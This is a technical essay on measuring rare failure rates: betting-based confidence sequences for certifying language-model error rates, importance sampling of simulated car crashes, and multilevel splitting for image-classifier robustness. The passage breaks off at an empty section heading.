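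Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, removes the relative error's remaining dependence on p. For each trial, the operator draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and adds up the times until the r-th hit. The distribution of the total, T, depends on p only through its scale, so the relative error of the estimate (r − 1)/T has exactly the same distribution at every p. Huber also proves a lower limit on the number of trials needed by any method that works for all p below one half. For 10% relative error with 95% confidence, that limit is about 80/p trials. With ordinary trials, a better stopping rule can therefore reduce the constant but cannot remove the factor of 1/p.

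If p is zero or far below what the operator expected, the required number of hits may never arrive, so she has to set a maximum number of trials. If she reaches that maximum first, she gets only an upper bound on p, without an estimate of known relative error. Rules that stop on precision can instead stop too early. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) warns that this can happen with a rule based on estimated relative error if the average happens to look large compared with the variance. A rule that waits for a narrow textbook confidence interval is even worse for rare events, because that interval has zero width until the first hit.

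### Confidence sequences from bets

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value of p with probability at least 1 − α. The operator can check the interval after every trial and stop whenever she likes, because the guarantee covers every interval in the series, including the one she stops on. Hait dates the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. One way to build such a sequence is to bet against values of p.

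To bet against the claim that p is at least m, the operator starts with imaginary wealth of 1. Before each trial she picks a stake λ, and the result multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(m − X),

where X is 1 for a hit and 0 for a clean trial. If the claim is true, the average of this factor is 1 + λ(m − p), which is at most 1, so on average she can't make money. If the true p is lower than m, she can.

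If the claim is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose she stops when her wealth first reaches 1/α. Since the game is never in her favour, her expected wealth when she stops is still at most 1. Her wealth can't be negative, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α. That probability therefore can't exceed α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so she rejects the claim if her wealth ever grows from 1 to 20.

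If she runs one such game for every candidate value m, the values she has not yet rejected form the confidence set. She wrongly rejects the true p only if her wealth in its game reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time over the whole run. Statisticians call such a wealth process an e-process: it is never negative, starts at 1, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim is true. The trials don't have to be identical, and she may even choose the next request based on earlier answers, provided that under the claim the chance of a hit, given everything so far, is at least m.

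### What one hit costs

The largest stake that keeps her wealth from going negative is λ = 1/(1 − m). *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which certifies language models' error rates by betting, sets the same limit. For m = 0.001, this stake multiplies her wealth by 1/(1 − 0.001) after each clean trial, so her wealth passes 20 after 2,995 clean trials. A fixed-size test requires the same number, so checking after every trial requires no extra trials as long as there are no hits.

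The drawback is that the first hit multiplies her wealth by zero. Values of p that she has already rejected stay rejected, but she can never reject another. If the first hit comes at trial 1,001, her upper bound stays at 0.3% however long she continues. For a model with p = 0.0001, ten times lower than she needs, the first hit comes before trial 2,995 about 26% of the time.

If the bettor stakes less than the maximum, she keeps some of her wealth after a failure. At nine-tenths of the maximum, she loses 90% of her wealth on a failure and earns nine-tenths of what the maximum stake would earn on a clean trial. Her wealth then tracks Wald's likelihood ratio for p = 0.0001 against p = 0.001. Wealth grows fastest when she stakes a fraction 1 − p/m of the maximum, where p is the true failure rate and m is the limit being tested. This is the Kelly criterion. With this stake, certifying p ≤ 0.001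 takes about 4,500 trials on average if the true rate is 0.0001, and about 19,500 if it is 0.0005.

She doesn't know p, so she can hedge by dividing her initial wealth among several stakes. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, and a hit can bankrupt only the part she staked in full. The figures below are the total number of trials needed to certify p ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence, rounded to the nearest hundred.

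| Hits | Fixed-size bound, one planned check | Full stake | Nine-tenths stake | Half stake | Wealth split between full and nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 6,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 4,700 | never | 5,900 | 7,400 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 | never | 8,400 | 8,800 | 9,200 |

The split requires about 5% more trials than the full stake when there are no hits, but it lets her recover from a hit. That seems worthwhile for most evaluations.

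The choice of confidence sequence matters far more than the choice of stake. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a "stitched" Hoeffding bound, which is the observed failure rate plus

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/α) / (2n)).

With no failures, this bound falls to 0.001 only after about 3.4 million trials, more than a thousand times as many as betting the full stake needs. Repeated checking accounts for little of the difference, since a Hoeffding bound for a single planned check would still need 1.5 million. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for outcomes that vary as much as fair coin flips, so its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even when failures are rare and the results hardly vary. The number of trials needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/p², compared with 1/p for a bet.

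Stitching divides the sample sizes into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and gives each block a share of α. Mohandas states the formula without deriving it, and a standard derivation would give a slightly wider bound. The bound does little harm in the paper's experiment, which tested only whether a model's chance of a false answer to a given question was below 40%, with at most 40 answers per question. Under the formula, no question can pass before 17 answers or fail before seven, but the paper reports that easy questions passed after 9.3 answers on average and hard ones failed after 6.1. The experiment therefore probably did not follow the rule as written.

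### Stopping rules for language-model benchmarks

Most of the stopping methods published for language models in 2026 set out to measure average accuracy with fewer graded answers. *CELEUS* (2026) is the most developed of those based on betting. It starts from a fixed pool of test items whose grades are unknown, and a small, cheap model predicts the larger model's error on each one. The evaluator then grades items one at a time, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable. At each step she computes

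(known errors + predicted errors on the rest)/N + (actual error − predicted error)/(Nq),

where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability with which she picked the latest item. The last term corrects the predictions, so the average of this quantity is the pool's true error rate even if the predictions are bad. She bets on the quantity as if it were a trial, with part of her wealth on the error rate being higher than each candidate value and part on its being lower. She stops once the interval is five percentage points wide.

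The experiments used three benchmarks, on sentiment, general knowledge and news topics, and six pairings of a small model with a larger one. *CELEUS* needed a median of between 3,156 and 5,840 graded items, 54–62% fewer than ordinary betting on uniformly drawn items. Much of this saving came from drawing without replacement and from how the method builds its intervals, since a version with no predictions and uniform sampling already saved 37–46%. In a separate simulation with a nominal error rate of 5%, the intervals from *CELEUS* missed the true value 2.1% of the time. Those from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time because Cer-Eval used the same data to group the items and to compute the intervals.

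None of those three benchmarks involves rare failures, and the method as published couldn't certify p ≤ 0.001 on them. The method widens its interval by a Hoeffding term to extend a result from the pool to the population, and the size of that term depends on the size of the pool. For the largest pool, 127,600 items, the term is about 0.4 percentage points on each side, and grading every item would not reduce it. Reducing the term alone to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million items.

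Hsu and Shekhar also estimate average accuracy, but they take their predictions from the records of earlier models on the same questions. At each step, their rule picks questions to build evidence as fast as possible against both ends of the current interval. The rule works well only if the predictions are good. If it gives some questions a very small chance of selection, the largest safe stake also shrinks, and the interval narrows slowly. On several synthetic datasets, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

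*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports that a Hoeffding-based stopping rule halved the cost of model calls. Reliability levels in its tests ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%, so failures were common there too.

Hait's analysis is useful to an evaluator who cares about several kinds of request. If she wants one bound for a specified mixture of requests, she can draw from that mixture and run a single confidence sequence on the pooled results. Getting a separate guarantee for each of J types and then combining them takes at least J times as many samples in a simple symmetric case. She can also draw from a different mixture and reweight the results, but large weights widen the intervals, as they do in importance sampling.

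*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that takes a Bayesian approach. It fits a hierarchical model, in which each test item has its own success rate and the rates follow a common distribution. Testing stops when the 97% credible interval for the average success rate is less than five percentage points wide, or when further trials have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine tests of about 2,000 planned trials each, stopping early cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

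The success rates in the tests scored as right or wrong were about 5%, 50% and 83%. Pilditch recognises that early stopping is dangerous for rarer events, and the package multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine tests triggered this safeguard, so he checked it on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, testing continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%.

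That is the only test near the rare range in these papers' main results or in Pilditch's appendices on the safeguard, and it is still some way from one in a thousand. For numerical stability, the package also restricts each item's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its estimate of the average can't fall below 0.25% even after a million trials without a failure.

### Whether a posterior needs correcting

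Pilditch applies no correction for repeated checking, and many Bayesians would say that none is needed. To illustrate their argument, suppose two operators each run 1,000 trials and get two hits, the second on the last trial. One had planned to run 1,000 trials and the other to stop at the second hit. In both cases the probability of the results is a constant times p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸. Only the constant depends on the plan, and it cancels when they compute the posterior. With a uniform prior, both get a 95% upper credible bound of 0.63%.

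The frequentist unbiased estimate is 0.2% for the first operator and 0.1% for the second, and the upper confidence bounds are 0.63% and 0.47%. A Bayesian finds this difference absurd, because an operator's private intentions carry no information about the model. This view is called the stopping rule principle, and Pilditch cites it as a main reason for using Bayesian methods in sequential testing.

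The reason to correct for repeated checks is the error rate over many evaluations. A uniform prior gives almost the same upper bound as the fixed-size method, so an operator who stops as soon as the posterior probability of p ≤ 0.001 reaches 95% will stop at almost the same point as one who keeps checking the fixed-size bound. If p is just above 0.001, either operator will falsely announce success about 11% of the time within four checks, and will almost certainly do so eventually if the checks continue.

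A Bayesian can accept that calculation but deny that it matters. If the failure rates of the models she tests follow her prior, at most 5% of those she certifies will be above the limit, whatever her stopping rule. She will certify some models with rates just above 0.001, but enough with rates below it to keep the share within 5%. This argument holds only if the prior is realistic. A developer who adjusts each model until it almost passes will produce many with failure rates just above the limit, and a uniform prior describes those models poorly.

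The optstop package also departs from the ideal case. Pilditch notes that the principle requires a prior fixed in advance, while optstop's prior for single items depends on the data. He argues that this prior's influence fades quickly and that the important decisions use the group-level model, whose prior is fixed. In his simulations, however, that model's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time when items differed moderately. He attributes the gap to small samples and says the package guarantees the width of its intervals but not their coverage.

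An operator can use a prior and still have a guarantee that holds for every p. She divides her initial wealth among the possible rates below 0.001 in proportion to the prior, and bets on each with the matching stake. Her total wealth is the average likelihood of the data under the prior divided by their likelihood at p = 0.001, and Ville's inequality applies to it. With a uniform prior between 0 and 0.001, she needs about 4,500 clean trials instead of 2,995. She needs fewer if the prior puts more weight near zero. If the prior is wrong, the evaluation takes longer, but the guarantee still holds.

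## Importance sampling of simulated car crashes

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, according to the formula behind the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would require enough driving to observe 96 deaths, which is about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

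The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to 275 million miles, with 271.3 million driven without a human driver through June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact*. This is enough to compare injury crashes by type. Over the same distance in the same places, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The figures are 93 and 7 for pedestrians, 65 and 9 for cyclists, and 169 and 88 for rear-end collisions. All these differences are statistically significant, but the difference in head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where Waymo had 9 against an expected 13, is not yet. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and those for injuries depend on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported.

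Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistical test. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over the miles Waymo has driven, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the RAND standard. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND conclusion but notes that it requires the same system and the same pattern of driving throughout the test. Waymo's total combines many software releases. A developer who wants the death rate of next month's release can't wait for another 275 million miles, so simulation is the obvious alternative.

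### The weighted estimate

Crashes are as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road. Importance sampling makes them common on purpose and then corrects for it. Let f(x) be the probability density of a traffic situation x in natural driving, and let I(x) be 1 if the situation ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The engineer draws n situations from another density g, the proposal, which favours dangerous ones. Each situation has an importance weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and the estimate is

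p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

If the proposal makes a certain kind of crash 1,000 times as common as it is in nature, each such crash counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. The average of one term under the proposal is

∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = p.

Since g cancels, the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every situation in which a crash can happen. The choice of proposal matters because of the variance, which is

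[∫ I(x) f(x)²/g(x) dx − p²] / n.

The integral becomes very large if the proposal rarely generates some crashes that are fairly common in natural driving. It is smallest when g(x) = I(x) f(x)/p, the natural distribution restricted to crashes. Every draw is then a crash with weight exactly p, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the right answer. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, point out that nobody can use this ideal proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p. Engineers can still try to approximate it.

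### A normal variable above 5

The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Direct sampling needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the engineer instead draws from a normal distribution with mean 5 and the same variance, the weight of a draw x is e^(12.5 − 5x). The integral in the variance formula is then e²⁵ × P(Z > 10), where Z is standard normal, which is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.68 times p². The relative error is therefore √(5.68/n), which falls to 10% at about 570 draws.

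| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that are hits | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct sampling) | 0.00003% | 350,000,000 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 120,000,000 |

Almost every draw from a proposal with mean 10 is a hit, but the resulting estimate is hardly better than one from direct sampling. Most draws land near 10, where the original distribution has almost no probability. The hits just above 5 account for most of p, but the proposal rarely produces them, and their weights can be as high as 3.5 million times p. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) also warn that more frequent hits don't necessarily produce a better estimate.

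### The cross-entropy method

In a traffic simulation, the engineer doesn't know in advance where the crashes are. The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal within a chosen family g_θ, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean θ. It looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal g*, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(g*/g_θ) under g*. Only g_θ depends on θ, so the divergence is smallest where

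∫ I(x) f(x) log g_θ(x) dx

is largest. Weighted draws from any earlier proposal can estimate this integral. The first batch will usually contain no crashes, so the method starts with a milder event and makes it more severe in each round.

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current proposal, which at first is the natural distribution, and give each a score for how near it came to a crash.
2. Set a temporary threshold that the most dangerous 10% of the batch pass. If this is more severe than the real event, use the real event instead.
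3. Among the situations past the threshold, find the θ that maximises Σ w(xᵢ) log g_θ(xᵢ), and make g_θ the new proposal.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the real event, then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute p̂.

For a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the new mean in the third step is the weighted average of the situations past the threshold. In the example above, with batches large enough that random variation is negligible, the thresholds are 1.28, 3.04, 4.60 and 5, and the proposal's mean moves to 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and 5.19. Four rounds are enough to reach an event that occurs, on average, once in 3.5 million draws under direct sampling.

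### Missed regions

Now suppose that a hit is any value above 5 or below −4. The probability of a hit is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all from values below −4. An engineer who knows only about the hits above 5 takes 570 draws from the normal with mean 5. The chance that any of them falls below −4 is less than 10⁻¹⁶. Her estimate is therefore about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, more than 100 times too low, yet she calculates a relative error of about 10%.

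The estimate is still unbiased, because a draw below −4 would have a weight above 10¹⁴ and make up for all the runs without one, but no one will ever see such a draw. Arief and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a normal variable and a two-part event. With any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles on the probability of the part the proposal covers, and the apparent error stays small.

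In a two-dimensional test with probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, a cross-entropy search limited to a single normal distribution found only one of the event's two main regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet its reported error was below 5% in all but the most extreme setting. Allowing a mixture of two normal distributions fixed the problem, but the engineer has to know that two are needed. A car might crash both when another vehicle cuts in and when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and a search that finds the first kind of crash can miss the second.

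The usual check on a weighted sample is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

with the sums taken over the hits. It equals the number of hits if their weights are all the same, and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. The 570 draws from the normal with mean 5 include about 285 hits, with an effective sample size of about 85. This number warns the engineer about uneven weights, but a region with no draws contributes no weights. It is therefore 85 whether or not values below −4 count as hits.

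As another check, the weights of all draws, including those that aren't hits, should average 1. A much lower average means that the proposal has missed regions where the original distribution has substantial probability. For a rare event, the average is almost always much lower than 1. For example, the normal with mean 5 rarely produces values near 0, where most of the original distribution lies, but this does no harm because there are no hits there. The weights can't show whether a region the proposal missed contains hits.

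### Mixing in the original distribution

The standard precaution is a defensive mixture, εf + (1 − ε)g, which takes a share ε of the draws from the original distribution f and the rest from g. Since the mixture's density is never less than εf, no weight can exceed 1/ε, and the variance can't be more than about 1/ε times that of direct sampling. With ε = 10%, estimating the chance that a normal variable exceeds 5 takes only about 640 draws instead of 570.

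However, the mixture doesn't find missed regions quickly. In the two-part example, only about 64 of the 640 draws come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is about 0.2%. The estimate is still more than 100 times too low in nearly every experiment.

The engineer can at least bound the total probability of the regions she may have missed. If 64 draws from the original distribution contain no unexpected hit, that probability is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million such draws, as many as direct sampling needs for the same bound. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the number of draws needed for an estimate, but a guarantee takes as many as before unless the engineer knows something about where the hits lie.

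Arief and colleagues assume that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. If so, whenever a simulated situation ends safely, all milder ones are safe too. They train a neural network to separate safe situations from dangerous ones, and adjust its cut-off until it classifies as safe only situations that the simulations have shown to be safe. An optimisation program then finds the most likely point in each part of the region not classified as safe, and the proposal is a mixture with one component for each point. This region contains every crash and some safe situations, so its probability is an upper bound on p. In the two-dimensional test, the true value was always below the estimated bound. But the assumption could easily fail for a real car. A very close cut-in might trigger the emergency brakes in time, while a slightly milder one triggers them too late.

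Stopping as soon as the estimate looks stable is also unsafe. Hits with large weights are rare, and until one occurs, both the estimate and its apparent error are too low, so a run that is missing its most important hits can look more stable than a good one. Zhao and colleagues stopped when the estimated half-width of an 80% confidence interval fell below 20% of the estimate. They also ran the simulation without importance sampling and got the same rate of near misses, which is much stronger evidence that the estimate was right. That check is practical only for fairly common events. For rarer ones, an engineer can fix the number of draws in advance and repeat the whole search from different starting points, although every search may still miss the same region.

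### Speed-ups in three driving studies

Zhao and colleagues simulated how a car with cruise control and automatic emergency braking responds when another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. They based their model of the cut-ins on 173,692 lane changes in which the gap between the vehicles was closing, out of 403,581 lane changes recorded in Michigan. The model used the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time to collision at the current speeds. The cross-entropy search could alter the gap and the time to collision. It mainly shortened the gap to produce conflicts, in which the car enters a zone around the other vehicle. To produce crashes, it shortened the time to collision, which the emergency brakes respond to, and barely changed the gap.

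They report that the method needs 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles than natural driving. Much of this saving comes from simulating only lane changes, since the recorded cars drove 7.64 miles for each lane change in which the gap was closing. Measuring the conflict rate took 5,900 runs with direct simulation of lane changes and 364 with importance sampling. Importance sampling therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of 16, and the remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only lane changes. The total saving is larger for crashes, about 11,700 times, because crashes are much rarer than conflicts.

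O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested complete driving systems, including one that steered using simulated camera images. The tested car shared 2 km of a California motorway with five others, driven by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The search could alter about 500 quantities, including 404 network weights. It changed them so that the other cars boxed in the tested car and the traffic behind it drove 20% faster. A hit was a drive in which the time to collision fell below a threshold. Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many hits as direct sampling.

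That figure leaves out the simulations used in the search. For a car that steered mainly by lidar (a laser sensor), the search used 500,000 simulations and the final estimate another 100,000. At the rarest threshold reported, the estimate was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have given a standard error of about 0.5 × 10⁻⁵. For the camera-based car, the search used only 20,000 simulations, and the method still did better than direct sampling even counting the search.

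O'Kelly and colleagues' estimates may also be too low. At seven of the eight thresholds they tabulate, importance sampling gave a lower figure than direct sampling. The largest gap was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.5 standard errors. Chance could explain these seven results, which aren't independent because each set of simulations supplied the figures for several thresholds. But the same pattern would appear if importance sampling had missed a region where crashes occur. The proposal distribution had a single peak, and its variance for the cars' starting positions and speeds was half that of the natural distribution, so it could easily have undersampled less typical crashes.

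In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. Each of those vehicles makes many decisions in one drive, and the weight of the drive is the product of their ratios. If the proposal altered every decision, the product would vary enormously. A decision that keeps its natural probability contributes a ratio of 1, so altering only the decisions that matter limits this variation. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and kept the dangerous ones. One example, from the University of Michigan's test centre, Mcity, is another driver running a red light.

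Feng and colleagues report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster while keeping the estimate unbiased. They also put a real car on highway and urban test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The speed-up is relative to natural driving, as in the lane-change study, so it isn't comparable with the factor of 2 to 20 over direct simulation.

### Errors in the traffic model

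The main objection to all of these studies is that they estimate p for the simulator rather than for real traffic. If f describes real traffic badly, importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the wrong number. Rare events also depend on the part of f that the data describe worst. Zhao and colleagues had to choose a distribution for the inverse of the time to collision, an inverse that is high when a crash is near. An exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted the recorded lane changes almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler.

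This choice may have had a large effect on the crash rate, which depended mainly on the time to collision. An exponential variable exceeds ten times its mean with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. For a Pareto variable with the same mean and a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1), the probability is 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than twelve times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the difference.

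O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that engineers can estimate the traffic distribution. They reply that the method still finds dangerous situations efficiently when the model is wrong. This is a good reason to use it for debugging, but it doesn't support using it to estimate how often crashes happen. They also train several imitation networks and draw from a distribution fitted to them, so their estimate reflects some of the uncertainty about how people drive. However, all the networks learned from the same recordings and may share the same gaps.

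Trying several traffic models is more practical. If the engineer has saved the simulated situations, she can replace f with another density and recalculate the weights without running the simulator again. If two plausible models give estimates that differ twelvefold, the crash probability isn't known to within 10%, however many draws she makes. The new weights can be very uneven if the second model gives high probability to situations that the proposal rarely produced, but this problem does show up as a low effective sample size.

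Feng and colleagues tested a real car on a track, which removes errors in the model of the car but not in the model of the traffic. Real driving can test both models. With 271.3 million miles of driving, a developer can compare the simulator's predicted rates of intersection and pedestrian crashes with the observed rates. Agreement would make the simulator's predictions for deaths more credible, although fatal crashes may have different causes.

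Developers can also simulate crashes that happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method needs no traffic model, but it can't give a death rate per mile, because the sample leaves out every situation that human drivers survived and the software would not.

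## Multilevel splitting for image classifiers

Importance sampling works badly when a trial has many random parts. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If a proposal alters every pixel, the picture's weight is the product of 784 ratios, one for each pixel. Even if each ratio has a variance of only 0.01, the weight has a variance of about 2,400.

Multilevel splitting approaches the rare event in stages and needs no weights. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* to measure how often random noise changes a classifier's answer. Each trial takes the same image, changes every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), and runs the classifier. A trial is a hit if the label changes, so p is the share of noisy versions of that image that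 get a different label. Researchers have since found better ways to move the samples and added an error guarantee, but the basic derivation is the same.

### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Splitting needs a score s(x) that rises as a trial x comes closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. A sample that reaches zero has also passed every lower level, so

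p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each factor is 0.1, nine of them multiply to 10⁻⁹. A thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor fairly well, but it is difficult to get samples that are already above the previous level.

John von Neumann had the idea of multilevel splitting during the Manhattan Project but never published it, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020). Kahn and Harris published it in 1951, in a paper on particle transmission. Au and Beck developed a version for engineering reliability in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). Cérou and Guyader addressed the problem that engineers often don't know enough about a system to place the levels in advance, in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (2007).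 If two levels are too far apart, no sample gets from one to the next and the estimate is zero.

The adaptive version takes its levels from the samples:

1. Draw N noisy images and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the best 10% reach. If that is above zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above the level.
4. If the level is zero, stop. Otherwise discard the samples below it and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
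5. Move each copy M times by a Markov chain that stays above the level, then return to step 2.

Each move in the last step proposes a small random change to the noisy image. If the result is still within ε of the original image and above the level, the copy moves there; otherwise it stays where it is. A step from one allowed image to another is as likely as the reverse step, so the moves keep the samples uniformly distributed over the allowed region. After enough moves, a copy is effectively an independent draw from that region.

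### Nine levels to one in a billion

A share of 0.1 estimated from 1,000 independent samples has a relative variance (the square of the relative error) of 0.009, by the formula for direct sampling. The relative variances of independent factors approximately add up, so nine levels give 0.081, or a relative error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need 1/(0.081 × 10⁻⁹), or about 12 billion, trials for the same precision.

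Splitting draws only 1,000 new samples, but every move requires a run of the classifier. With 1,000 moves per copy, as in some of Webb and colleagues' experiments, each round takes a million runs, so the eight rounds needed for nine levels take about eight million.

| Event probability p | Idealised relative error | Classifier runs with splitting | Direct trials for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
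| 10⁻³ | 16% | 2 million | 37,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 23% | 5 million | 19 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28% | 8 million | 12 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 33% | 11 million | 9 trillion |

The computation needed for splitting grows with the number of levels, and so with the logarithm of 1/p, while direct sampling needs computation that grows with 1/p. Splitting is not worth the effort for a failure that happens once in a thousand trials.

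The errors in the table are the best case. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) analysed the method in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, assuming that every copy becomes an independent draw. Webb and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that the estimate is unbiased under this assumption. In practice, copies still resemble their parents after a limited number of moves, which increases the error.

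### Webb and colleagues' experiments

A classifier gives each label a number, called a logit, and chooses the label with the highest logit. Webb and colleagues define the score as the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the original label. The score is negative while the original label has the highest logit, and it reaches zero when another label ties with it. Computing the score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces the logits.

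The first experiment used a network small enough for formal verification, in which software tries to prove that no allowed input breaks a stated rule. The network had six inputs and predicted whether two cars would collide. Of the 500 rules tested, 172 could be broken. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per level, correctly identified which rules these were. Direct sampling with 10 billion trials found no violation for eight of the 172. Direct sampling took about three minutes per rule, compared with three seconds for a typical run of splitting.

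They then tested classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. On the largest network, which had about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while five million direct trials took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for direct trials to count them. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, but CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves.

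In one experiment the estimates went down to a cut-off of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to check by counting failures in random samples. In the collision test, the detailed comparisons with direct sampling stopped at about 3 in 10 million. For rarer events, the main evidence is that the estimates fell smoothly as ε shrank and that 30 repeated runs gave nearly the same answer. But both could happen even if every run missed the same failures. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ is meaningless as a failure rate in use, because other causes of failure, such as a broken camera, are far more likely. It is better read as a measure of how far the classifier is from making a mistake.

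### What a probability adds to a proof

A formal verifier returns "not robust" both for an image whose label changes in half of all noisy versions and for one whose label changes in one of every 10³⁰. The probability of a label change distinguishes these cases, and a manufacturer can compare it with its accepted level of risk. Verification is also NP-hard, so verifiers are unlikely to scale to large networks without approximations.

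Webb and colleagues applied splitting to a network that they trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which aims at provable robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They found that the network already resisted most random noise of that size before this training began. The training improved its resistance to noise of 0.2, but resistance to noise of 0.3 started to fall after about 20 rounds. The researchers couldn't have measured these effects with Wong and Kolter's certificates, because computing certificates for 0.2 or 0.3 took more memory than they had.

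Certificates and splitting can be combined to bound the share of images that are robust. A certificate proves that an image is robust, so the share of certified images is a lower limit. When splitting reaches zero, it produces a misclassified image, which proves that the original is not robust. The share of images where it finds none is therefore an upper limit, even if the search works badly. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) gives both figures for MNIST. For changes of up to 0.015, a fast verifier certified 82% of images and the paper's version of splitting passed 99%. For changes of up to 0.1, the figures were 22% and 85%, which leaves most of the images undecided.

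The case for a proof is strongest when someone is trying to cause the failure. An attacker doesn't draw noise at random, so it hardly matters to her that only one noisy image in 10³⁰ is misclassified. A tiny p is therefore reassuring about sensor noise but is very weak evidence of safety against attacks. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest misclassified image may matter more in that situation. According to Franceschi and colleagues, deliberate noise needs only about 1/√d of the strength of random noise to change the label of an input with d dimensions, which is about 1/28 for MNIST.

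### A test with a stated error rate

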